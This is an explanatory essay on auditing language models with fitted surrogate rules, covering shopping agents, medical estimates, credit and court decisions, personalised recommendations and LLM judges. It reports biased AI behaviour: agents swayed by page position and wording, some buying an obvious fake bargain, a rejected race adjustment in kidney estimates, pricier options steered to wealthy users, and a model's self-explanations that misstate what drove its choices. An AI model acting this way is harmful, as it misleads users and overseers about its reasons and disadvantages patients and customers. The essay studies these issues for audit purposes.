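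One way to compare the features is by how much a seller could raise the price after an improvement without losing sales. Moving from the bottom row to the top row offsets roughly a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase for Gemini. The "Overall Pick" tag offsets a 138% increase for Gemini. Advertising can still help a product despite the penalty for the "Sponsored" tag. For Claude, the tag lowers a product's score by 0.135, while the top row raises it by 1.224, so an advertisement that buys a place in the top row raises the score far more than the tag lowers it. The tag in this experiment was just a label on the page, and models might respond differently if an operator wrote sponsorship into their instructions.

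The position effects persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list of product data, so they don't come from the way the models process images. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effects. Also telling them to prioritise price made them considerably more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" tag, but some position effect remained. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top.

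### What the product constants hide

The equation leaves much unexplained because the constants $\theta_j$ absorb whatever stays the same about a product across pages, such as its brand, picture and description. If Claude likes a particular fitness watch, the constant for that watch is high, but the equation doesn't show why. That constant also doesn't help predict choices about a watch that wasn't in the experiment.

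The constants partly reflect the wording of the listings. In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite the description of one product per category, without inventing features, and then repeated the same 200 pages. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 for GPT-4.1 and 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages combine many small or absent effects with a few very large ones. In three quarters of the combinations of category and model, the change was not statistically significant, but one new description raised a mousepad's share with GPT-4.1 by 21.8 points. The experiment shows that wording can change the choice, but identifying the words responsible would require randomising phrases, as the main experiment randomised tags.

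*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a different set-up, in which software intercepts an existing web page and changes its prices or ratings, or adds a nudge, before the agent sees it. The MIT Media Lab, where the project is based, reports more than 80,000 experiments with 17 models. The agents' choices shifted substantially and predictably, which suggests that sensitivity to such features is not peculiar to one mock shop.

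### Weights that don't add up

The shopping equation is additive, like any weighted scorecard. Allouah and colleagues also ran simpler experiments that happen to test this assumption severely. They showed the agents eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. The instructions did not mention price.

When one product was discounted by 10%, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it every time, and GPT-4.1 chose it 98.8% of the time. The fitted weights predict much lower rates. For Claude, they predict about 14% on average, barely above the 12.5% expected from random choice. Even if the discounted product were always in the model's favourite position, the predicted rates would be 30% for Claude, 41% for GPT-4.1 and 24% for Gemini.

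There are at least two explanations. The models may use price as a tie-breaker, so that even a small discount decides the choice when everything else is equal. Or the products in the main experiment may differ in many ways that the equation doesn't include. Those differences would make the choices look noisy and the effect of price look small, and the noise would disappear when the products are identical. In either case, the weights describe an average over pages of assorted products and shouldn't be used to predict choices on a page of near-identical ones.

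The older models fail differently. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper product 64% of the time when the discount was 1%, 37% when it was 5% and 33% when it was 10%. A single weight on the logarithm of price can't reproduce this, because a weight small enough to explain the misses at 1% predicts fewer than one miss in a hundred at 5%. In explaining some failures, the agents treated all the prices as the same, which suggests that they ignore differences below some threshold. In explaining others, they recognised the cheaper product but said they preferred the standard or most common price. Either possible rule can be written in one line of a program, but the fitted equation can't represent it.

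Averaging can also make a model's rule look more complicated than it is. If a model picked the best-rated product on half of all pages and the cheapest on the other half, each choice would use one feature, but the fitted equation would give weight to both, as if the model always traded them off. To tell these rules apart, an experimenter needs pages on which a third product is second best in both rating and price. A model that trades off rating and price would often pick that product, while a model that switches between them would never pick it. Pooling can hide differences between users in the same way, for instance if a model gave rich and poor customers different advice.

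Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Adding a term for every possible interaction is rarely practical, because ten features already make 45 pairs and each interaction takes more data to measure than a single feature's effect. In a balanced experiment with two yes-or-no features, estimating how much one changes the other's effect takes about four times as many queries as estimating either effect alone to the same precision.

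### Information the agent never requested

An experimenter might overlook an interaction that involves the effort of getting information. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University studied it with a simulated shop called Tool-Lab. Their work had not been peer-reviewed when Market Business News reported on it after an October 2026 revision. A model in Tool-Lab has to request each piece of information about a product separately instead of seeing a full page, so the researchers know what it looked at before it chose.

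In one experiment, eight language models chose between packages of coffee. A large package can cost more but be cheaper by weight, so a model needs both the price and the weight to find the lowest unit price. The researchers varied whether the instruction clearly asked for the lowest price by weight or was vaguer, and whether each request for information cost a simulated $10. The table gives the share of sessions in which the models chose the lowest unit price, averaged across the eight.

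| Instruction | Free information | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

The cost lowered the share by 60 points with a vague instruction but by only 11 with a specific one. Starting closer to 100% doesn't fully explain the smaller drop, because an additive choice model fitted to the other three cells predicts only 44% for the specific instruction with costly information, about half the actual figure. The gap is large, but the individual models differed, so the averages don't describe any one of them exactly.

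The record of requests suggests a likely reason: when information was costly and the instruction vague, the models often didn't ask for the package's weight or the cents in the price. Few real shops put dollars and cents in separate fields, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field. Models could still fail to ask for the weight.

A model that never requested the package weight couldn't compute the unit price, but someone building a surrogate from the purchases alone might conclude that the model gives unit price a low weight. Telling the model that unit price is important might fix the problem, as the specific instruction largely did. A better surrogate would first predict which facts the agent requests, then predict its choice using only those facts. The $10 charge was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial shopping assistants,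 though real agents also have limits on time and on the number of pages they open.

### A bargain that was too good

The agent-buying equations describe models from 2025. Search Engine Journal published unreviewed tests that its writer ran in November 2026 on nine newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The tests are an illustration rather than firm evidence, but they include a case that no ordinary scorecard can handle.

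In 6,156 trials, models shopped for Christmas presents from invented listings, ten for each of six presents. The order of the listings changed in each trial. Most listings were identical except for one advantage, such as a higher rating, a lower price or a full refund. In about half the trials, one listing was an obvious fake, with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price between a fifth and a quarter of the others'.

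Without the fake, the listing rated 4.9 received 78% of the purchases and the one with a lower price received 16%. The writer concludes that rating determines the choice, but the test can't establish this because it tried only one size of each advantage. If the discount had been twice as big, the lower-priced listing might have been chosen more often. The test shows which of these particular listings was preferred, but it can't separate the importance of rating from the size of the rating gap. Varying rating and price at random, as Allouah and colleagues did, would have made that possible.

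When the fake product was available, the models bought it 37% of the time. They bought it on 65% of trips when it was listed first and on 34% when it was elsewhere. The share also varied with the wording of the request: 19% when it stated no preference, 40% when it asked for the very best and 53% when it asked for the best value. So the weight these models give to a low price or a high rating isn't fixed, and a surrogate fitted to one request may fail on another.

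The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Haiku bought the fake in 60% of trips, while Claude Opus never bought it in 360. Any rule that adds up credit for high ratings, many reviews and low prices would almost certainly rank the fake first. A program that reproduces Opus's choices would need something else, perhaps a veto such as "reject a listing that costs less than half as much as the others", coded as a single condition before the ranking. The test doesn't show which condition Opus applied, because the fake always had its suspicious price, rating and review count together. Giving each of these features to a separate listing would narrow it down.

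### Fitted weights in a simulated market

Other researchers can put the fitted weights into a formula and simulate millions of purchases without paying for queries. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) does this to study what happens when online platforms and sellers learn to exploit shopping agents.

Affonso's simulated market has six sellers, a platform and a shopping agent. The sellers choose how aggressively to polish their descriptions and how much to pay for prominence, and the platform chooses how to rank the products. Both learn by trial and error what earns the most. The agent is a fixed choice formula, not a language model. It gives credit for quality, subtracts for price and adds bonuses for position, endorsement, polished descriptions and decoys. Affonso set the size of these bonuses with reference to published measurements, including those of Allouah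 and colleagues.

Consumer surplus (here, the quality of the product bought minus its price) was 0.303 in a fair market. When only the platform learned, it fell by 27%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because the better sellers could afford more polish and the platform still ranked by quality. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%, more than twice the 17.4% drop that the separate effects add up to. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, since the platform and sellers together harm consumers without any agreement.

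The position bonus drives most of this result. With that bonus alone, the harm was still 29.4%. It therefore matters a lot whether real agents favour the top of the page as strongly as the formula does. Affonso cites the agent-buying study as showing that Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the listings 77% of the time, with similar patterns for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's fitted weight of 1.224 implies the 77%. GPT-4.1's weight gives a similar 74%, but Gemini's gives 59%, much closer to an even split. Affonso also says the study implies position effects eight to ten times as large as the variation from quality and price. That is hard to reconcile with the weights, which imply that an extra 0.1 in rating affects Gemini's choices more than a place in the top row does, and GPT-4.1's nearly as much.

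Affonso's use of a formula is reasonable, because his experiment would take far too many rounds to run with real language models. The four main conditions, with 100 trials of 20,000 rounds each, add up to 8 million rounds. He also reports 82 robustness checks with different learning methods, formulas and parameters, and the effect disappeared only when he removed the agent's biases. These checks support the claim that if agents choose roughly as the formula does, platforms and sellers can learn to exploit them at consumers' expense. They can't show that agents do choose this way, because every check uses a formula in place of the agent.

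This gap is more serious because the simulated sellers and platforms learn to do whatever earns the most under the formula, which may lead them to pages unlike any on which researchers measured the weights. For example, more aggressive polishing always makes a product more attractive in the formula, but most of the rewritten descriptions in the agent-buying study had no significant effect. A real agent might also reject an overdone listing, as Claude Opus rejected the fake bargain.

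A simple test would be to save a few thousand of the pages that the simulated platforms and sellers arrive at, turn them into readable listings, and have real shopping agents choose from them. If the agents' choices reduced consumer surplus about as much as the formula's choices did, the 37.1% figure would be a much more credible forecast.

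## Bias: when a feature counts that should not

A model is biased when its output depends on a feature that, by a stated norm, should not count or should count differently. A surrogate program can measure the dependence, but the norm has to come from elsewhere. For example, a place in the top row changes what a shopping agent buys, and whether that is bias depends on how much position ought to count. A shopper would probably say it should not count at all, while a shop that sells its top row to advertisers might be happy with the result.

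Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A standard equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The 2021 version dropped this factor because scientists had rejected the reasoning behind it. If a language model applies the factor, its surrogate looks the same whichever equation is standard, but an auditor would have called the model correct in 2009 and would call it biased today.

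Suppose a bank's model gives extra points to applicants from certain postcodes. One norm is accuracy, under which a postcode should count only as far as it predicts actual repayment. Another is the bank's own policy, which might forbid the use of postcodes even if they are predictive. A third is equal treatment, under which an applicant's chance of a loan shouldn't depend on, say, ethnic group. The same extra points can satisfy one norm and violate another, so an auditor who reports a bias has to say which norm the model violated.

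### Medical knowledge as the standard

Han and colleagues tested for the rejected race factor in their kidney experiment. They gave the same three models as in their heart disease experiment invented patients with random ages, sexes and creatinine levels, described each as White or Black, and asked for one estimate per patient. Then they fitted the medical equation itself to the answers:

$$\text{eGFR}=\mu\cdot\min\left(\tfrac{c}{\alpha},1\right)^{\beta_1}\cdot\max\left(\tfrac{c}{\alpha},1\right)^{\beta_2}\cdot\gamma^{\text{age}}\cdot\delta^{\text{female}}\cdot\varepsilon^{\text{Black}}$$

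Here eGFR is the estimated filtration rate, $c$ is the creatinine level, and $\alpha$ is a reference level that differs by sex. "Female" and "Black" are 1 or 0. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a weighted sum, which ordinary linear regression can fit. The factor $\varepsilon$ is 1 if race makes no difference.

| Source of the estimates | Race factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 1.149 to 1.158 |
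| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 1.224 to 1.230 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 1.005 to 1.010 |
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 1.144 to 1.170 |

Suppose a clinic investigates everyone with an estimate below 60. If a White patient's estimate is 55, an otherwise identical Black patient would get about 63 from GPT-4 and 67 from Claude, so the clinic would not investigate and would miss the problem. Han and colleagues warn that such overestimates can delay diagnosis and treatment. Gemini's factor also differs from 1 by a statistically significant amount, but it would raise the estimate only from 55 to 55.4.

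GPT-4's factor is so close to the one in the 2009 equation that the model may have learned that equation from its training data. Claude's is clearly larger, so copying the equation can't be the whole explanation. Both factors are averages, and the effect could differ greatly between patients.

A related experiment on lung function, where medicine has also abandoned race adjustments, found racial differences in all three models' estimates. GPT-4 estimated that Black women can breathe out 0.162 litres less than White women of the same age and height, while the difference for men was 0.013 litres.

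The evidence for errors about heart disease is weaker. High uric acid goes with a higher risk, but the equation for Gemini gave it a negative weight. Each extra milligram per decilitre lowered the predicted ten-year risk by only 0.046 percentage points, whereas diabetes raised it by 4.9 points, so the wrong sign would hardly affect any patient. It may also be due to chance, because Han and colleagues' intervals appear to treat the ten answers per patient as independent. At a temperature of zero, those answers are probably almost identical. If so, the intervals should be about three times as wide, and the one for uric acid would include zero. The kidney experiment used one answer per patient, so it doesn't have this problem.

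Newer models may behave differently from these three. Han and colleagues also point out that finding no bias with this method doesn't prove there is none, since the auditor may have left out the feature that matters.

### When there is no equation to compare with

Banks have no agreed formula for predicting who will repay a loan. For problems like this, Tan and colleagues proposed in 2018 that an auditor fit one readable rule to the model's outputs and another of the same form to actual outcomes, then compare the two. If a good postcode adds 20 points in the rule fitted to the model but only 5 in the rule fitted to actual repayments, the model gives postcodes more weight than the repayment data support. The lens model makes the same comparison for human judges.

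The second rule, which is fitted to outcomes, can be no more reliable than the record of those outcomes. The record is incomplete because a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It can also reflect earlier unfairness. If the bank charged one group higher interest, more people in that group would default, and the second rule would make low scores for them look accurate.

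### A court's weights and a bank's

*Whose Alignment?* replaces the outcomes with an organisation's past decisions. It fits one rule to those decisions and another to a language model's decisions on the same cases, and compares the two lists of weights by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\beta_{\text{org}}\cdot\beta_{\text{model}}}{\lVert\beta_{\text{org}}\rVert\,\lVert\beta_{\text{model}}\rVert}$$

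The similarity is 1 if the relative weights are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If a bank gives income a weight of 3 and time in the current job a weight of 1, and a model gives them weights of 1 and 3, the similarity is 0.6.

The first organisation was the European Court of Human Rights, with 1,000 decisions about the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini turned each case into 45 yes-or-no features covering matters such as delays and legal counsel, and ten models then decided the cases. The similarity between a model's feature weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini may have benefited from having coded the cases itself, but Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost the same. Models with weights closer to the court's also reached its verdicts more often.

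When the prompt listed the features the court treated as strong, moderate or weak, GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose to about 0.70. This is a useful fix for an organisation that only wants a model to follow its policy.

The second data set, published in 1994, contains 1,000 German consumer credit cases, whose ratings *Whose Alignment?* treats as the bank's decisions. On a balanced sample, five models matched 44% to 54% of these decisions, about as well as a coin toss, while a rule fitted to them matched 71.5%. The cosine similarity between each model's rule and the bank's was never above 0.06. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet both had a similarity near zero. Cosine similarity does not capture this difference because it leaves out the constant in each rule, which affects how lenient the model is overall, so an auditor should also report approval rates.

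The bank's rule relied on two features that anti-discrimination law now protects. It gave a relative weight of 0.16 to a field that combines sex with personal status and 0.13 to being a foreign worker, compared with 0.17 for time in employment. The language models gave these two features average weights of 0.08 and 0.11, which is too little by the bank's past policy but too much under a norm that forbids using them at all.

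Describing the bank's weights in the prompt moved the models' weights towards the bank's on ordinary features. The average weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the weight on loan duration from 0.06 to 0.18. The weight on foreign-worker status fell in four models and stayed the same in the fifth, and the weight on sex and personal status barely changed. Safety training may have made the models less likely to use protected features, or they may be unable to adopt some policies regardless of content. *Whose Alignment?* does not establish which explanation is right. A further experiment could tell the models that the bank cares a great deal about something odd but harmless, such as whether the applicant owns a telephone. If they gave that feature more weight, the safety-training explanation would become more likely.

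The models' own descriptions of their decisions would have misled an auditor. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the fitted weights show that this status affected its decisions much less than those labels suggest.

### A gap between groups with no weight on the group

A model can treat two groups very differently without using group membership. Suppose a lender's model approves 90% of applicants from favoured postcodes and 40% of those from elsewhere, whatever group they belong to. In group A, 80% of applicants live in favoured postcodes, compared with 30% in group B. The approval rates are then

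$$\text{A: } 0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.4=0.80 \qquad \text{B: } 0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.4=0.55$$

The model approves group A 25 percentage points more often. But a surrogate that includes both postcode and group correctly gives group a weight of zero, because changing only the group on an application would not change the chance of approval. Postcode is a proxy, a feature that carries information about another feature, in this case group.

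Direct dependence is different. Suppose the model also lowered every group B applicant's chance by 10 points, regardless of postcode. Group B's approval rate would fall to 45%, and the surrogate would show the penalty. In general, the gap is

$$\text{gap}=d+(h_A-h_B)(p_f-p_o)$$

where $d$ is the direct penalty, $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the shares of each group in favoured postcodes, and $p_f$ and $p_o$ are the approval rates in favoured and other postcodes before any penalty. The second term is $0.5\times0.5$, or 25 points. How much of the gap the surrogate attributes to the group depends on the features the auditor allows:

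| Features in the surrogate | Gap without a direct penalty | Gap with a 10-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Group only | 25 points | 35 points |
| Group and postcode | 0 points | 10 points |

An auditor should report both rows. The rule with only the group shows how much less often group B gets a loan, but readers could conclude from it that deleting the group from the application form would help. Without a direct penalty for group membership, deleting it would change nothing. The rule with the postcode identifies what the lender would have to change, but if it were reported alone, the lender could say that the model ignores group membership and do nothing about the gap in loans.

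Without the direct penalty, the model satisfies the norm that people who differ only in their group should have the same chance of approval, but not the norm that both groups should have similar approval rates. Whether the postcode should count at all is a separate question, which depends partly on whether people in favoured postcodes are more likely to repay.

Randomised queries are useful for separating features, but they hide this kind of gap. If an auditor assigns postcodes at random, half of each group lands in a favoured postcode and the model approves 65% of both groups. The queries still reveal the approval rates of 90% in favoured postcodes and 40% elsewhere. To find the real gap between the groups, the auditor has to combine those rates with data on where the groups live.

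The auditor should also use a surrogate that returns probabilities, because one that returns only yes or no can exaggerate or hide the gap between groups. The best yes-or-no rule based on postcode approves everyone in favoured postcodes and nobody else, which implies approval rates of 80% and 30%, a gap twice the real one. The best yes-or-no rule based on group alone approves everyone, because the model approves more than half of each group, so it shows no gap.

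### Dearer flights for richer users

Personal assistants with access to a user's email have plenty of information that could affect a recommendation. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, tests how 13 models use that information. It reports 325,000 experiments on flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes in computer science.

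The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, by combining five attributes with two values each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each user made the same kind of request, such as saying they needed to be in Chicago for a meeting, and the agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. Depending on the experiment, the agent could look up the user's attributes or had to work them out from emails. The researchers measured the average price recommended to wealthy users minus the average for users in financial trouble. This difference is the weight on wealth in a surrogate whose only feature is wealth.

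Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthy users than to poorer ones. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, versus $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5. The gaps arose partly because models steered poorer users to cheaper options. Compared with recommendations made without user data, flights were on average $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poorer users.

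Whether this is a bias depends on what the user wants. Wealthier users may prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that a gap in response to a neutral request could be good service. That doesn't justify a gap when the user asks for the cheapest option, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were much smaller, at $21 and $20. Giving a price limit in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that a model may interpret "cheapest" as cheap for that user, an interpretation that a dollar limit rules out.

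The researchers also blocked one attribute at a time. Blocking financial data cut the gap for flights to about $20 or less in the capable models. Blocking employment data often left the gap in place and sometimes widened it. GPT-5.5's gap for insurance rose by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month, though another passage of the preprint gives the higher figure as $151, which would be a rise of 24%. The gap also grew by 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 12% for Claude Opus 4.8.

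A likely explanation for this is that job details had diluted the effect of the financial data. With employment hidden, the agent could still see the financial data and had less to weigh against a large bank balance. Priyanshu and colleagues instead attribute the result to proxies, arguing that wealth shows up in many places, so hiding one of them leaves others. That is doubtful because their 32 profiles contain every combination of attributes. A wealthy user is as likely as a poor one to have an hourly job, so employment carries no information about wealth in this experiment.

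The design also makes blocking financial data look more effective than it would be in practice. In these profiles, wealth is unrelated to the other four attributes, so blocking the data is bound to remove almost all of the gap. Real executives tend to have more money than hourly workers and live in richer areas. If an agent recommends more expensive flights to executives, wealthy users as a group will still pay more after the financial data are blocked, just as group B still gets fewer loans in the postcode example. An auditor could estimate the remaining gap by weighting each of the 32 profiles by how common it is in the population.

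The inbox tests are closer to ordinary use. When the models could open all the emails, the average gap for flights was about a third of what it was when they had direct access to the attributes. Restricting which emails they could open could widen the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of $91 when it could open every email and $175 when it could open only two, and in 97% of the two-email trials it chose the two about money.

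The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. OpenAI also says the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*.

### Judges that ignore position and punish citations

Instructions also set the norm for language models that judge which of two answers is better. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) told their judges to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants that wrote them. They then changed one thing at a time, for example by swapping the two answers or adding a made-up citation to one.

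A judge may also change its verdict by chance, so the researchers sent each original prompt twice. Their measure, the excess, is the share of verdicts that change when they alter the prompt minus the share that change when they repeat it. If a judge changes 26 verdicts in 100 after the alteration and 10 in 100 after the repetition, the excess is 16 percentage points.

The study counts an excess as a bias only if its whole 95% interval lies above 5 in 100. It tested seven ordinary language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Of the 88 combinations of typed decision model and test, 81 showed a statistically significant effect, but only 43 met this minimum. By the same standard, an auditor would probably ignore Gemini's race factor of 1.008.

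In one test, Lukassen and colleagues added a note saying that an assistant identified as Black, female, a refugee or a member of another group. As a control, they used a note saying that it identified as a software engineer. For the typical typed decision model, the identity notes had an excess of 3 and the neutral note had 4, so the small effect came from adding any note at all. Without the control, an auditor might have reported it as prejudice. Kev 4B was an exception, with 9 for the identity notes and 5 for the neutral one. The test is artificial because identity usually shows through names, dialect or subject matter, and a model that ignores an explicit label could still respond to those.

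Two of the ordinary language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, date from the years of early research on such biases, and five are from 2026. The table gives the excess after swapping the answers and after adding a fake citation to the better answer. The last column gives the change in how often the judge picked the answer with the citation.

| Judge | Swapped order | Fake citation on better answer | Change in picks of cited answer |
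|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 7 | +6 points |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 14 | −14 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 29 | −32 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 31 | −36 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 35 | −39 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 29 | −38 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 26 | −36 points |

The position effect has nearly disappeared in the newer models, while the citation effect has grown and reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with a citation, but all five models from 2026 favoured answers without one. An auditor who tested only for the well-known position bias would miss this change and conclude that judges had become much fairer.

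Placing the citation only on the worse answer would also be misleading, because the model would look like an excellent judge when it was mostly rejecting whichever answer had the citation. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the better answer 59% of the time without citations, 94% when the worse answer had one, and 27% when the better answer did. A surrogate fitted to results from both placements would show the negative weight on citations.

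The norm is less clear for citations than for position. The instructions did not cover them, and the citations were invented, some implausibly. Marking an answer down for a fake source is a bias if a judge should care only about the rest of the answer, but it may be good judgement if honesty counts. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could settle whether the judges are wrong to do this.

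A model can also have a much larger bias than the model it was built from. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, the excess was 6 for Qwen3.8-27B and 26 for Perplexity Decider, a typed decision model made from Qwen3.8-27B. An audit of the original model would have missed most of that effect.

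## Rules and reasons: what a matching rule does not show

When a short rule predicts a model's answers very well, it is tempting to conclude that the model follows that rule. The argument goes like this:

1. The rule matches the model's answers on nearly all held-out inputs.
2. So close a match would be very unlikely unless the model used the rule.
3. So the model probably uses the rule.

An experimenter can check premise 1 by counting. Premise 2 is harder, because it is a claim about every other rule the model might be using. Let $R_1$ be the surrogate's rule, $R_2$ a rival and $D$ the test results. By Bayes' theorem,

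$$\frac{P(R_1\mid D)}{P(R_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid R_1)}{P(D\mid R_2)}$$

The last fraction compares how well the two rules predict the results. If both rules predict the same answer for an input, testing the model on that input doesn't change the fraction, provided the model would depart from either rule equally often. In the invented log of hotel recommendations, "choose the first" and "choose the cheaper" agreed on 196 of the 200 requests, so those 196 requests didn't help decide between them.

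### How a wrong rule can match

Features are often correlated. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice, where software predicts whether somebody will be arrested again after release. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate that used race could match the predictions fairly well. A defendant who read the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the model had used race.

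Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use widely. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear equation to its scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused the model of racial bias. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, which alone could give race a weight in the equation. Suppose the scores fall steeply with age until 25 and then level off. A straight line would predict scores that are too low for the youngest defendants. If defendants in one racial group are more often very young, fitting the equation will put a weight on race to make up the difference. Rudin claims only that ProPublica's equation couldn't show whether COMPAS uses race.

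Randomised queries prevent this error, because a randomly assigned feature is unrelated to age. But many rules can still fit the results. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers based on ten yes-or-no features, which can combine in 1,024 ways. If an experimenter tests 1,000 of these combinations, the other 24 could each have either answer, so $2^{24}$ rules, or about 17 million, fit all the results. Most of these rules are long lists of exceptions that nobody would propose. If the experimenter chose the 1,000 combinations at random, a short rule that matches all of them is probably right about most of the others too. But a combination on which the model behaves badly could still be among the 24 that were not tested.

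A rule can even have the wrong form and still match well. For example, a judge might rate hotels by multiplying a score for cleanliness by a score for location. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and all combinations are equally common, the best weighted sum of the two scores has a correlation of 0.93 with the judge's ratings, even though the judge multiplies them. But the sum is far off for hotels that score very high on one measure and very low on the other. It gives 0.25 to a filthy hotel in a perfect location, the same as to a hotel that is average on both, whereas the judge gives the filthy hotel zero.

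### The psychologist with a complicated method

Psychologists faced this problem with human judges long before it arose with language models. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, fitted weighted sums to people's judgments. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each, and the best weighted sum correlated 0.948 with the ratings. When the judge rated the same people again some days later, the two sets of ratings correlated less strongly than that, so the sum captured essentially everything stable in the ratings.

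Hoffman did not conclude that the judge was adding up numbers. He argued that even perfect prediction would not reveal the mental process, because different formulas can give the same answers. His example was

$$J=X+Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad J=\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}$$

The expression under the root is $(X+Y)^2$, so the formulas agree whenever $X+Y$ is not negative. They differ if, for example, $X$ is −3 and $Y$ is 1, when they give −2 and 2. If all the scores are positive, the formulas give the same result in every case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls a surrogate "faithful" only if it equals the model on every input in the domain of interest. Hoffman's formulas meet even this standard for positive scores, yet they describe different calculations.

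He called such models paramorphic, a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so a chemist who works out only the formula can't tell them apart.

One of Hoffman's cases gives particular reason to doubt judges' own accounts of how they decide. A counselling psychologist, whom he calls D, rated people's sociability from eight personality scales and described an elaborate method. D said a high rating required at least two of three particular scales to be well above average and a fourth to be average or low. Other scales counted in pairs, and only at the extremes. Hoffman built a model with these features that correlated 0.88 with D's ratings. A plain weighted sum did slightly better, at 0.91.

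D's method may have been simpler than D believed. Hoffman leans towards this explanation, but warns that he is generalising from one person. Or D may really have looked for patterns, but Hoffman's complicated model captured the wrong ones, and the sum did well for the same reason as in the hotel example. We can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) undermined another argument that such sums capture a judge's policy. A weighted sum fitted to a judge's predictions often predicts the real outcome better than the judge does. Several researchers, including Dawes, had explained this by saying that the sum extracts the judge's underlying policy and removes the inconsistency. Dawes and Corrigan then tried sums with random weights, fixing only whether each feature counted for or against. The table gives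 the average correlations with the outcome.

| Task | Judges | Sum fitted to the judge | Sum with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

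Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, so the success of the fitted sums is poor evidence that the judges had a good policy to extract. These figures compare each sum with the truth, so they don't show that random weights would predict the judges' own answers equally well. But Dawes also points out that if $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ have a correlation of 0.80. A surrogate could therefore get the relative importance of two features backwards and still track the model fairly closely.

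### Two assistants that pick the first hotel

Suppose two travel assistants, A and B, always recommend the first hotel on the list. Assistant A treats the order as information about quality, because many sites put their best-rated hotels at the top. Assistant B has a plain position effect, meaning that whatever comes first gets a bonus. Their surrogates are identical:

```python
def recommend(hotels):
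    return hotels[0]
```

This program has 100% fidelity for both assistants. Shuffling the hotels doesn't change this, because both assistants still pick whichever hotel is listed first. The assistants behave differently only when the prompt also explains the order.

| What the prompt says about the order | Assistant A picks | Assistant B picks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The first hotel | The first hotel |
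| The order is random | The hotel with the best ratings and price | The first hotel |
| The list runs from worst to best | The last hotel | The first hotel |

The last row is the better test. A model with a weak position effect might change its pick after any remark about the order, simply because the remark draws attention to the other features, but it would be much less likely to switch to the last hotel.

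The two assistants also need different repairs. For A, the site can add a true sentence about how it sorts the list, but that would not fix B. For B, the site could have it score each hotel in a separate prompt, where no hotel comes first, and then recommend the one with the highest score. Shuffling the list without saying so would be a bad repair for both. It would stop hotels from buying a recommendation, but travellers would get a hotel chosen at random.

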